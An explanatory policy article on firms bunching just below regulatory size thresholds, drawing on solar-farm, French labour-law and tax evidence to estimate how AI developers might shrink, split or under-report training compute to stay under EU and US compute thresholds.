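# Bunching below regulatory size thresholds and graduated designs for compute tiers

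## What bunching is and which compute thresholds exist

Bunching is an unusual concentration of firms, incomes or projects just below the size at which a rule begins to apply. Economists have studied it around tax, labour, monitoring and reporting rules. It now matters for AI policy because the European Union and three US states impose duties based on how much computation went into training an AI model. A developer could avoid those duties by keeping training computation below the threshold, or by appearing to.

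### A cluster at 49.9 megawatts

English solar farms are a clear example of bunching. Under the Planning Act 2008, a solar farm with a capacity of more than 50 megawatts (MW) was a "nationally significant infrastructure project" and needed consent from a government minister. Anything smaller needed only planning permission from the local council. By December 2024 developers had built or planned 174 farms at 49.9 MW and proposed none between 50 and 99.9 MW, according to Solar Energy UK's *Solar industry welcomes English planning reforms* (2024), a press release from the industry's trade association. The association had an interest in a higher limit, but Lloyd and Green, both of the property firm Savills, found the same gap in a larger count. Of 1,844 ground-mounted projects that had won permission or were awaiting a decision between 2010 and 2024, only 12 exceeded 50 MW, and the smallest of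 those was 138 MW.

Developers bunched below 50 MW because crossing it raised their costs and lengthened the wait for permission. Frankham and Alpaca Communications' *6 months on* (2026), a consultants' paper for solar developers, estimates that national consent for a farm just over the old threshold costs roughly £750,000 to £2 million in full and takes three to four and a half years. The council's planning fee for the same farm is £182,805. Council permission usually takes 12 to 18 months, or 18 to 30 if the council refuses and the developer wins on appeal. The council fee leaves out the surveys and paperwork behind any application, so the real jump in cost is smaller than the gap between these figures, but the comparison of waiting times is more reliable.

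The 50 MW line is a *threshold*, the size at which an obligation begins to apply. The *compliance cost* is everything the obligation costs the developer, including delay, audits and disclosure as well as fees. This threshold is a *notch* because the total compliance cost jumps at 50 MW. A 51 MW farm bears the full cost, which the electricity from one extra megawatt will not cover, whereas a 138 MW farm can spread it over 88 extra megawatts. A notch therefore causes projects to cluster just below the threshold and leaves a band of sizes above it empty.

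A *kink* is milder because the cost of each further unit changes at the threshold, but the total does not jump. The council's fee, for example, rises by about £1,700 for each extra hectare between the two farm sizes that Frankham and Alpaca Communications work through. If the council doubled that rate beyond 80 hectares, the fee for the first 80 would stay the same. Some developers would stop at 80, but none would have a reason to skip the sizes just above it.

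To measure how much bunching a threshold causes, researchers must estimate the *counterfactual distribution*, the sizes that would exist without the threshold. The *excess mass* is the number of observations just below the threshold minus the number this distribution predicts there. If 30 of the 174 farms would have been near 49.9 MW anyway, because the field or the grid connection limited them to that size, the excess mass would be 144.

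The government later raised the threshold, which allows a crude check for bunching below the new one. Mills & Reeve's *Solar NSIP threshold raised to 100MW* (2026) records that it consulted on 150 MW, settled on 100 MW for England, and brought the change into force on 31 December 2025. Frankham and Alpaca Communications list seven early projects in the newly opened range, with capacities of 55, 60, 98, 98, 99.9, 99.9 and 100 MW. The 100 MW project still falls to the council, because the national regime covers only projects *above* 100 MW. These seven are only early examples, and two of the five largest had started out on the national route. Still, a preference for round numbers would not explain a capacity of 99.9 MW. According to Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament, the impact assessment for the change included plans to look for clustering below the new limit.

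### Shrinking, splitting and under-reporting

A cluster below a line can come about in three ways, and they matter differently to a regulator.

Some developers actually build less to stay below a threshold. Frankham and Alpaca Communications describe a developer whose network operator offers a 75 MW grid connection. Under the old limit, that developer would often scale the farm down to 50 MW and leave 25 MW of the connection idle, and society would lose whatever the extra capacity would have produced.

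*Splitting* means dividing one activity into parts that each fall below the threshold. In 2022 Newark and Sherwood District Council received applications from one agent for two 49.9 MW solar farms on adjoining land with one overall landowner. The agent was acting for two companies with the same address. The council asked the Planning Inspectorate, the national planning authority, whether it should treat the farms as one project. In its *Advice to Newark and Sherwood District Council* (2022), the Inspectorate did not give a ruling. It replied that the answer might depend on whether the farms would share a grid connection, whether one contractor would build both at the same time, and whether one company would operate them. It then knew of no court decision on the question. A later judgment, reported in the law firm TLT's note *Adjacent solar developments ruled not to be a single NSIP*, gives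 part of an answer. The decision depended mainly on whether two neighbouring farms needed each other to generate electricity. They did not, so the court did not count the new farm as an extension of the old one.

None of this proves that the developer at Newark and Sherwood was evading the rules, since two farms can sit side by side for ordinary commercial reasons. Splitting is generally hard to regulate because the regulator has to decide when to count two projects as one, and developers can learn from each test it adopts which connection to avoid.

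Under-reporting changes the number on the form without changing the activity. In 2014 an objector in Hampshire wrote to the Planning Inspectorate about a proposed solar farm with a declared capacity of 49 MW and 205,656 panels. The farm would exceed 50 MW if each panel could produce more than about 243 watts, which explains why the objector was suspicious. The Planning Inspectorate's reply, *Advice to Alan Josling* (2014), conceded that the Act did not define "capacity", offered a definition from another regulation, and warned that nobody could rely on it as legal advice.

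Ten years later, the ambiguity was still producing lawsuits. Fordham (2024), the High Court judgment in *Ian Galloway, R (on the application of) v Durham County Council*, sets out two recognised ways to measure a solar farm's capacity. One adds up the maximum output of the panels in direct current, and the other adds up the capacity of the inverters, which convert that output into alternating current for the grid. FTB Chambers' *High Court Rules in Test Case on 'Overplanting' of Solar Farms* (2025) describes a Nottinghamshire farm of 49.9 MW in alternating current whose panels add up to 78.54 MW in direct current. A judge rejected all six grounds of a challenge to its planning permission. Nobody under-reported anything here, and there are good engineering reasons for surplus panels, which degrade with age and rarely reach their rated output in the field. But a farm that stays below a 50 MW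 threshold measured in alternating current can have close to 80 MW of panels measured in direct current.

Actually shrinking to stay below a threshold at least reduces the activity that worried the legislator, while splitting or under-reporting avoids oversight without reducing the activity. A count of farms at 49.9 MW doesn't show which of the three happened.

### Training compute, and two things a line can measure

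The AI equivalent of the megawatt is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. *Training compute* is the number of FLOP used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with hardware speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP per second corresponds to the car's speed. Because the numbers are so large, people write them as powers of ten, and 10^26 is ten times 10^25.

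Legislators like training compute as a measure because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, developers can estimate it before training starts, and only developers with large budgets can reach the highest values. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, adds that compute is "easy to count and hard to fake", but the first claim is doubtful because, according to the law journal article, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long stage in which the model learns from broad data, and omit test runs and later fine-tuning. The EU's count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California's includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own output. One model can therefore have several totals, just as the Nottinghamshire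 solar farm has two capacities, and near a threshold the choice of total may decide whether the duties apply.

All of these thresholds apply to one model at a time. A regulator could instead set duties for a cloud customer, a company that rents computing power from someone else's data centre, according to the total volume it uses or reserves. A *compute tier* is a band of computing volume that carries its own set of obligations, and it can be based on either measure. The two measures cover different firms because a customer's total includes *inference*, the computation a finished model performs when it answers users. For a popular service, inference can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. A firm that has never trained a model could reach the top tier through inference alone.

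The ways to avoid each threshold also differ. To stay below a threshold on training, a developer has to train a smaller model or find some way to divide the training. To stay below a threshold on customer volume, a customer may only need to open an account with a second provider, since each provider sees only the chips it rents out.

### The lines in December 2026

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the compute threshold of 10^26 operations into American policy, at a time when no model on the market had reached it. President Trump revoked the order, but the threshold remains in state law. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* traces this history and finds no strong technical basis for the figure. The table below combines the paper's summary of current law with Rijo's account and a new federal rule on data centres.

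| Instrument | Status | Line | What follows above it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of "systemic risk", which the developer can contest; notification within two weeks | Center for Data Innovation; Rijo |
| California SB 53 | Law | More than 10^26 operations | "Frontier model" duties, strictest for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Center for Data Innovation |
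| New York RAISE Act | Law; amendments signed 27 March 2026 | More than 10^26 | Same revenue test as California | Rijo |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | More than 10^26 | Matches California's definition | Center for Data Innovation |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft in the US House | More than 10^26 | Matches California's definition | Center for Data Innovation |
| US export rule on remote access | Interim rule, in force since 19 November 2026 | Over 12,000,000 units of chip capacity serving customers from China and certain other countries | Export licence | Morrison Foerster |

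The EU also has a lower threshold. Under European Commission guidelines of July 2025, a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that generates text, images or video counts as "general-purpose" and falls under the AI Act's rules for such models. Together, the two EU thresholds form a simple *graduated schedule*, in which obligations rise with size in several steps, or along a slope, instead of all at once.

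Few models are near each threshold, but the number is growing. By June 2025, a dozen developers had disclosed a total of 33 models that reached the European threshold, according to a tally by the research group Epoch AI that Rijo cites. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26, and Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

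Renting the chips for a training run costs roughly $14 million at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and $140 million at the American threshold of 10^26. This estimate assumes that the run uses Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip that performs at most about 10^15 operations per second, and that each chip achieves 40% of that speed and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP then takes about 7 million chip-hours. New York's legislators first paired their 10^26 threshold with a similar figure, a minimum compute cost of $100 million, but the March 2026 amendments removed that condition. Newer chips lower the cost of a run, while failed runs, experiments and salaries add to the total. The tenfold difference matters for avoidance because a duty that cost $1 million to meet would add about 7% to the cost of a run at the European threshold and less than 1% at the American one.

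### Checks on cloud customers

*Customer due diligence* means a cloud provider's checks on who its customers are and what they use the computing for. Until November 2026, US export controls gave providers little reason to do these checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs those controls, had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. So a Chinese company that could not buy certain chips could still rent time on them in a third country.

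The interim rule narrows that gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide that much to such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The requirement depends on knowledge of the customer, so operators have to find out who their customers are. This duty is narrower than the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal, which would require US cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer at any volume.

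Total processing performance multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation, so it measures speed rather than total computation. For the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, 12,000,000 units equal 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. Chips running continuously at that speed would need about five months to perform 10^25 operations and more than four years to perform 10^26. A customer could therefore stay under the export threshold and still, given enough time, train a model that crosses the European threshold.

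BIS anticipated that operators might split computing across sites to stay below the threshold, so it counts "linked" data centres together. These are sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster already advises operators with several sites to check whether theirs would count as linked, and to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese and similar customers from the rest.

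The closest official model for checks that grow with volume is a recently abolished provision of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule let sellers ship chips to a list of friendly countries without a licence. For certain shipments, the buyer had to certify that it would not pass the chips, or cloud access to them, outside those countries. Up to a cumulative 253,000,000 units of processing performance, the seller only had to obtain the certificate; above that, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first shipment, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The buyer made the same promise in both cases, so crossing the threshold added only the filing and the government's attention.

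## Estimating who would stay below a threshold

Before any data on avoidance exist, a regulator can estimate which developers would avoid a threshold. For each developer, the regulator compares the cost of crossing, F, with the loss from staying below when the developer would rather be above. The developer shrinks to stay below if that loss is smaller than F.

### Adding up the cost of crossing

F includes the costs that start when the developer crosses the threshold, except those it would have paid anyway. For a model above the European threshold, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties: evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure. A developer that already runs such evaluations pays little extra for them. But CSET judges that the EU's code of practice, which sets out how to meet these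 duties, goes far beyond current industry practice, so much of the cost would be new.

Each part of F needs its own estimate:

- Paperwork costs staff time and legal fees for as long as the duty lasts. Some of it requires people on call. Under the EU code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.
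- Audits and evaluations cost the auditor's fee plus the engineers and chips needed to run the tests.
- Delay costs the profit the developer loses for good while it waits, and only for weeks when the model would otherwise have been on sale.
- Disclosure costs whatever rivals gain from the information. This is the hardest item to price, and developers have a reason to exaggerate it.
- Liability costs the added chance of a penalty or lawsuit multiplied by its size.

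If crossing once brings the whole company under the rule, F should include the duties on its later models too.

Published figures help only a little. The EU code gives no cost estimate. The newsletter article reports a German government estimate of roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year afterward, but that is for "high-risk" systems, a different category in the AI Act. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put compliance at 0.07% to 1.34% of total investment for models of 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, or $35,000 to $670,000 on an investment of $50 million. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules at the time, and it estimated costs for a parliamentary draft that differs from the final law.

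The rest of this section uses an invented F of $2 million: $300,000 for paperwork, $700,000 for evaluations and an audit, $500,000 for disclosure, and $500,000 for a 1% chance of a $50 million penalty. The examples assume no delay at first.

### The empty range and the marginal buncher

The theory comes from research on income tax. Suppose a country taxes income at 20% and charges a further $1,000 once income passes $50,000. Someone who earns $51,000 keeps $39,800, while someone who earns exactly $50,000 keeps $40,000. Anyone who earns between $50,000 and $51,250 would keep more money, and have more free time, by earning exactly $50,000.

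Kleven and Waseem call this range *strictly dominated* in *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (2012, the working version of an article published in 2013). If people could adjust their incomes freely, nobody would earn an income in this range, whatever their preferences. The gap would also extend above the range, because someone who would otherwise have earned a little over $51,250 would take home too little more than at the threshold to justify the extra work.

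The *marginal buncher* is the person with the highest pre-notch income who still moves down to the threshold. This person is indifferent between stopping at the threshold and their best option above it. Everyone who would have earned more than the threshold but less than the marginal buncher also moves down to the threshold. So the regulator has to find the marginal buncher to estimate who would avoid a threshold.

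A fixed compliance cost, like the one that kept solar farms below 50 MW, has the same effect without any tax, as Kanbur and Keen point out in *Thresholds, Informality, and Partitions of Compliance* (2014). In their simplest case, income takes no effort to earn, so a firm that shrinks saves nothing on production. If the threshold is $100,000 and compliance costs $4,000, firms that could earn between $100,000 and $104,000 shrink.

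Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, adds production costs to the model. This brings it closer to AI training, where a smaller run needs fewer chips. The most productive firms then stay large and comply, a middle group clusters at the threshold, and the least productive would have been below it anyway. A higher fixed compliance cost leads larger firms to drop to the threshold.

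A kink also has a marginal buncher, but it leaves no empty range. If the tax rate rises from 20% to 30% on income above $50,000, everyone above the threshold has a reason to earn a little less. Those who would choose to earn less than $50,000 at the 30% rate stop at $50,000, because the 20% rate applies below it. In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, Saez (2010) used this reasoning to show that the amount of bunching is proportional to how strongly income responds to the tax rate. In US tax returns, he found clear bunching at the point where income tax first becomes due and, mainly among the self-employed, at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low earners.

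### A compute example

Let T be the threshold in FLOP and p the price of one FLOP, so a run exactly at the threshold costs pT. Suppose a run with compute C is worth A ln C to the developer, for some positive number A, so each doubling of compute adds the same value.

Without the rule, the developer adds compute until the value of the last FLOP, A/C, equals its price, p, so it chooses C = A/p. If this choice is r times the threshold T, then A = prT. The regulator cannot observe A, but it can at least ask how large a run the developer would have planned without the rule and use the answer to estimate r.

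Shrinking from rT to T changes two things:

- The developer loses value of A ln(rT) − A ln T, which equals prT ln r.
- It saves pT(r − 1) on compute.

The net loss is therefore pT(r ln r − r + 1).

The bracket is about 0.04 at r = 1.3, 0.39 at r = 2 and 14 at r = 10. Suppose, again for illustration, that pT is $50 million. By shrinking to T, a developer that wants 1.3T gives up about $17 million of value and saves $15 million on compute, for a net loss of about $2 million. That is almost exactly F, so the marginal buncher wants about 1.3T. Every developer that wants between T and 1.3T shrinks, so no run falls in that range. A developer that wants 2T would lose $19 million by shrinking, so it pays the $2 million instead. One that wants 10T would lose about $700 million.

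A developer whose preferred run is just above the threshold loses little by shrinking to it, because the last units of compute in that run are worth only slightly more than they cost. For r close to 1, the bracket is roughly (r − 1)²/2, so the marginal buncher's preferred run exceeds the threshold by a fraction of about √(2F/pT). Quadrupling F roughly doubles the range of developers that shrink their runs.

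Delay can raise F far more than paperwork does. The table assumes that the model would earn a profit of $2 million a week and that profit lost to delay is never recovered.

| F | What it might include | Largest run the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | Filing and legal advice only | 1.14T |
| $2 million | The full list, no delay | 1.30T |
| $10 million | The full list and a four-week delay | 1.70T |
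| $20 million | The full list and a nine-week delay | 2.02T |
| $50 million | The full list and a 24-week delay | 2.72T |

A larger developer would probably lose more per week of delay. But even if a developer that wants 10T earned ten times as much a week, shrinking would be cheaper only if the delay lasted more than about 35 weeks.

Only the ratio of F to pT matters, so the same duties cause more avoidance at a lower threshold. The earlier estimates put the rental cost of a run at $14 million at the European threshold and $140 million at the American one. At those prices, if F were $2 million, developers would shrink runs of up to 1.58 times the European threshold to stay below it, but only runs of up to 1.17 times the American threshold.

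To turn this range into a number of models, the regulator needs the counterfactual distribution, which is how many models of each size developers would train without the rule. Suppose they would train 40 models a year between T and 10T, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If F is $2 million, developers would shrink four or five of these models to the threshold. With a nine-week delay, they would shrink about 12.

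Using a logarithm assumes that a 1% rise in the price of compute makes a developer plan a run 1% smaller, and the answer is sensitive to this assumption. If the developer would cut the run by only 0.25%, the marginal buncher at F = $2 million falls from 1.30T to about 1.14T. If the cut would be 4%, the marginal buncher rises to about 1.66T. Developers also differ in how strongly they respond, so the real gap above a threshold would fill in gradually instead of ending at a sharp edge. In *Identification and Estimation of Labor Supply Elasticities from Kinked Budget Sets*, Dutz, Håvarstein and colleagues (2026) used data on self-employed Norwegians to jointly test the assumptions that everyone responds equally and that income itself does not affect how much people choose to earn, and rejected the combination.

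A kink for compute would be a 4% charge only on spending beyond T. A developer that would have chosen rT would then prefer rT/1.04, so only those that wanted between T and 1.04T would stop at T. If the 4% applied to the whole run once it passed T, the bill would jump by $2 million there, and developers that wanted up to about 1.34T would shrink their runs to T. Goff, in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, calls this second design a *proportional notch*, as opposed to a *pure notch* such as the fixed F.

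Shrinking to stay below a threshold does not always harm the public. In Kaplow's model, a firm that drops below the threshold causes more harm per unit of output because it escapes the rule, but it also produces less. In the compute example, the marginal buncher shrinks its run by about 23%. Under the crude assumption that risk is proportional to compute, this would raise total risk only if the duties would have cut risk per FLOP by more than 23%.

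### When splitting pays

A developer that shrinks gives up part of its activity, and the loss grows quickly with the size it wanted. A developer that splits keeps the whole activity and bears only the cost of splitting, S, which includes duplicated work, any loss of quality, legal advice, and the chance of a penalty if the regulator treats the parts as one.

A developer of any size saves money by splitting rather than paying F whenever S is less than F. If S is $1 million and F is $2 million, a developer that wants 1.1T still shrinks, because that costs it less than $1 million. Above about 1.21T, splitting is cheaper than shrinking, so the developer that wants 10T splits and nobody pays F.

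A regulator therefore has to analyse splitting separately. Raising the threshold makes the range of developers that shrink narrower relative to T, but it doesn't discourage a large developer from splitting if it can do so cheaply. Rules that count the parts together raise S. The US export rule, for example, counts linked data centres as one. Kanbur and Keen leave splitting out of their model, noting that its legality depends on each tax's grouping rules.

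S may also grow with the number of parts. Suppose each part beyond the first costs $500,000. A developer that wants 4T needs four parts and would pay $1.5 million, so it splits. One that wants 10T needs ten parts and would pay $4.5 million, so it pays F instead. Each extra part may cost a cloud customer almost nothing, since the customer only has to open another account. Splitting a single training run may greatly reduce its value, and that loss grows with the size of the run.

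Estimating under-reporting requires the same comparison, using the cost of concealment. Kanbur and Keen assume that this cost rises with a firm's income. Under the conditions they consider most relevant to policy, the smallest firms owe nothing, somewhat larger ones shrink, and the next group hides from the tax authority altogether. Still larger firms declare part of their income, and the largest comply in full. If concealment cost large firms as little as small ones, the largest would have no reason to comply.

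### What the model leaves out

The calculation assumes that developers can change size at no cost, and evidence from taxpayers strongly contradicts this. In Pakistan, Kleven and Waseem found that about 90% of wage earners, and 50% to 80% of the self-employed, stayed in income ranges where they could have taken home more by earning less. They estimate that if people could adjust freely, bunching would have been ten times larger among wage earners and two to five times larger among the self-employed. *Earnings Adjustment Frictions* (Gelber, Jones and Sacks, 2016) estimates a fixed adjustment cost of about $280 for Americans whose Social Security benefits fall when they earn above a limit.

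These figures probably overstate how many AI developers would fail to respond. The Pakistani taxpayers who stayed in a dominated range tended to be less experienced at filing and less sophisticated, whereas a company planning a $50 million run has lawyers to advise it. Its adjustment costs are more likely to come from contracts. If it has already paid for the chips and can't resell or reuse them, shrinking the run saves it no money. Its loss is then the full value forgone, prT ln r, and if F is $2 million, only developers that wanted up to about 1.04T would shrink their runs. A threshold announced after developers have reserved their chips would therefore cause less shrinking at first than later.

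The formula can overestimate or underestimate what a developer loses by staying below the threshold, because it treats the value of a run as independent of what rivals do. If most customers choose the best model, a developer that is alone in shrinking its run loses more than the formula predicts. If its closest rivals also stop at T, it loses less. Under the same rule, several developers might therefore all stay below the threshold or all cross it.

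F should include some of the effects of reputation, which can lower it. Some customers may prefer a supplier that has passed the checks, and being among the largest developers may help with investors and recruitment. A run that stops at 0.99T may also attract the regulator's attention. None of these effects has an obvious monetary value, so a careful estimate would give the marginal buncher for several values of F.

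Finally, a developer does not know a run's exact compute in advance, because restarts and, in the EU, fine-tuning add to the total. According to the law firm Steptoe, EU providers should estimate the total before starting a large run and notify the Commission if the estimate reaches the threshold. A developer that wants to stay below will leave a margin for error. If developers aim for 0.95T, the marginal buncher's planned run in the example falls from 1.30T to about 1.24T, because they have to shrink their runs further. But some developers that would have planned runs between 0.95T and T will also trim them, even though the rule was not meant to apply to runs of that size.

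## Evidence that firms stay small to avoid obligations

### The French cluster at 49 employees

The best-studied size threshold is in French labour law. In the years economists have examined most closely, a company that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council (an elected staff body with its own budget), a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme. Many companies seemed to stop just short of 50. In the tax returns for 2018, 1,213 companies reported 49 employees and only 537 reported 50, according to *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif* (Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah, 2025), a study for France Stratégie, the French government's policy institute.

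*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012, revised 2016) uses this cluster to estimate what the duties cost. It draws on the tax returns of all French firms from 1995 to 2007 and takes its main estimates from manufacturers in 2000. When the number of firms is plotted against their size on logarithmic scales, the points usually fall close to a straight line. The French line breaks at 50 employees, with too many firms at 46 to 49 and too few at 50 to about 59. After that the line resumes with the same slope but at a lower level, so firms are scarcer than expected at every larger size.

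In their model, a fixed cost would produce the spike and the gap but no lasting drop. They therefore attributed the drop to a cost that grows with each worker, which they estimated was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on wages. By their estimate, the French threshold is a small notch followed by a kink, because the total cost jumps by only about a fifth of one worker's annual pay at the 50th worker, then rises by 2.3% of a salary for each further worker. The 2.3% depends on how quickly they assume returns diminish as a firm grows, and the other assumptions they tried gave estimates from 0.7% to 5.9%.

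Firms also lingered below the threshold. Of those with exactly 49 employees, 12% still had 49 the next year, compared with 4% of firms at 47 and 2% at 52. Garicano and his co-authors estimate the loss to the French economy at 1.3% of GDP if wages adjust fully and 3.4% if they adjust only partly. The larger figure comes mainly from unemployment, so it would not apply to a threshold based on something other than the number of employees.

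Gourio and Roys (2014), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, fitted the same cluster with a model in which a firm pays once, the first time it reaches 50 employees. They estimated that payment at about one year of an average salary, and found that removing the rule would raise output per worker by less than 0.3%. Garicano and colleagues object that firms that had employed 50 or more people in the previous five years still clustered at 49, although under this model they would have already paid and had no reason to stay below 50. The estimated loss therefore depends on the model, even when the models are fitted to the same cluster.

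### What payroll records show

These studies all rely mainly on a headcount that the employer writes on a tax form. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, checked that number against social security records, which list every job with its dates and hours. When they used these records to rebuild each firm's headcount for 2002 to 2015 under the tax form's exact definition, the spike at 49 employees disappeared.

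A firm-by-firm comparison showed that about half of firms with fewer than 50 employees on the payroll declared too few on the tax form. At 50 employees, the proportion jumped to about 70%. Firms with 50 employees were unusually likely to leave out exactly one, and firms with 51 to leave out exactly two, which brought their declared count to 49. The pattern was still visible in firms more than 20 employees over the threshold. Careless bookkeeping could explain the errors in firms below 50, but it would not produce a count of 49 so often.

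A firm that under-declares its headcount normally faces no fine, because the tax office does not use the figure to calculate tax. But errors in payroll records expose a firm to heavy fines, as Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) explain in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, a policy brief on the same research. The legal duties depend on a third number, the full-time equivalent workforce. Trade unions and employees could not calculate it from the information open to them and could see only the declared figure, which is public. In practice, therefore, compliance depended on the declared figure. The share of firms with a works council rose from about 25% to 60% where the declared headcount reached 50, but did not jump where the true workforce reached 50.

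Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting and doubted that it mattered much. They pointed to France's 2,190 inspectors and to a rise in investment and hours per worker just below 50 employees, which a firm that only lied about its headcount would have no reason to report. They also found similar costs when they used payroll data, because their estimate depends mainly on how far the firm-size distribution shifts down above 50 and less on the spike. Askenazy and colleagues reply that inspectors look for undeclared workers and have no interest in the headcount on the tax form. They also found that payroll grew as fast at firms declaring 49 employees as at firms declaring 50 or more.

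In the French institute's study, Mikayelyan and colleagues consider payroll records more reliable than tax returns, where employers left the headcount blank in a third of cases and nobody checks the rest. The payroll data showed no marked cluster of firms just below 50 employees in either 2015 or 2022, but they showed a modest surplus of firms with 30 to 50 employees, compared with the straight line, and slightly slower growth among those firms. The threshold may therefore discourage some growth well before 50, but the surplus is weak evidence because firm sizes can depart from a straight line for other reasons.

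The cluster in tax returns has also been shrinking. In 2016 there were 39 firms with 50 or 51 employees for every 100 with 48 or 49, and by 2022 there were 52. One possible reason is a 2019 law under which a firm takes on the duties only after five consecutive years above the threshold. Another is that the social security agency has sent firms an official headcount each year since 2018, which they may copy into their returns.

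Company accounts measure the cost more directly, but they don't match what economists infer from the cluster. Askenazy and colleagues found that annual profit per employee fell from about €6,400 to €5,300 where the declared headcount reached 50, or about €55,000 for the whole firm. They attribute most of the fall to works councils and profit-sharing. However, they put the cost of a council budget of 0.2% of payroll at €29,000, when at their own hourly wage cost of €20 it would be about €3,000. With that corrected, the two duties explain roughly €30,000 of the €55,000. The 2.3% model implies a cost of under €7,000 for a firm with 50 workers. Estimates of a duty's cost based on bunching could therefore be off several-fold.

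The threshold may also affect what firms invent. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, matched French firms to their patents. The share of firms that innovate dips just below 50 employees, and firms there respond less to a rise in demand for their products. Using a model fitted to these patterns, they estimate that the rules lower total innovation by more than 5%. The loss is in small improvements rather than radical inventions, probably because a small improvement would push a firm only just over the threshold. However, they sort firms by declared headcount, so some of the firms they place just below 50 were really above it, which makes the comparison less precise.

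### Thresholds that bring scrutiny or disclosure

Firms in Spain avoid a threshold even though crossing it brings only closer monitoring. The tax authority's Large Taxpayers Unit monitors companies with reported revenue above €6 million, and Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found that companies bunch just below that figure. The response was stronger in industries where sales leave a paper trail, such as those that sell to other businesses. An inspector can check one company's invoices against its customer's, so the same amount of monitoring uncovers more. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez think most of these companies under-reported revenue rather than selling less. They conclude that Spain would gain from extending the stricter monitoring to smaller businesses.

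For compute tiers, this means a duty can cause avoidance even when the paperwork is light. In the invented example in the previous section, an audit and the risk of a penalty made up part of the $2 million. A developer with something to hide would pay much more to avoid the same audit, so it would be the most likely to stay below the threshold.

American listed companies face regulatory thresholds based on their *public float*, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. A company whose float passes $75 million, for example, has to file its reports sooner, and at one time nearly all such companies also had to pay an auditor to examine their internal financial controls. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) found bunching below several of these thresholds, which regulators introduced between 1992 and 2012.

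Ewens and his co-authors used this bunching to run the previous section's calculation in reverse. Keeping the float down is costly because the company forgoes outside capital or leaves more shares with insiders. If a company accepts that cost, avoiding the duties above the threshold must be worth at least as much to it. The number of companies that bunch therefore indicates how much the duties cost. Ewens and his co-authors estimate that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median listed company about 4% of its market value. They find that these costs explain only a small part of the long fall in the number of US listed companies.

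This method captures costs that no invoice records, such as the value of information revealed to rivals, but it has the weakness that appeared in France. If companies can cheaply lower their measured size without changing the business, many will do so even when the duties cost little. An analyst who assumes that staying small is expensive will then greatly overestimate what the duties cost.

### The Finnish payroll tax and the missing larger firms

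The studies so far mainly cover firms close to the threshold, but evidence from Finland suggests that most of the effect can occur among firms much further from it.

From 1973 to 2009, except in 1992 and 1993, Finland charged a higher payroll tax on firms with more capital. Capital was measured by annual depreciation, the loss in value of equipment and buildings that a firm deducts from its taxable profit. If depreciation exceeded €50,500, the firm's payroll tax rate rose by about 2.5 percentage points. The higher rate applied to the whole payroll, which made the threshold a notch. Firms just below it had average labour costs of about €209,000 a year, so crossing it would have cost a typical one around €5,000 a year.

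Parliament voted in November 2009 to abolish the threshold, and the repeal took effect in January 2010. *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* (Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju, 2026) uses records of every Finnish firm from 1996 to 2016 to compare the distribution of firm sizes before and after the repeal. Most bunching studies have to estimate what the distribution would look like without a threshold, but here the years after the repeal give a good idea of it.

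Their explanation starts from the fact that a firm that holds back this year begins next year from a smaller base. In their model, every firm is either small or large. Each year a small firm becomes large with probability *q*, and a large firm becomes small with probability *h*. The share of large firms settles at *q*/(*q* + *h*), where as many firms move up as down. If a threshold deters a fraction *p* of the firms that would have moved up, the chance of growing falls to (1 − *p*)*q*, and the share of large firms falls to (1 − *p*)*q* / ((1 − *p*)*q* + *h*).

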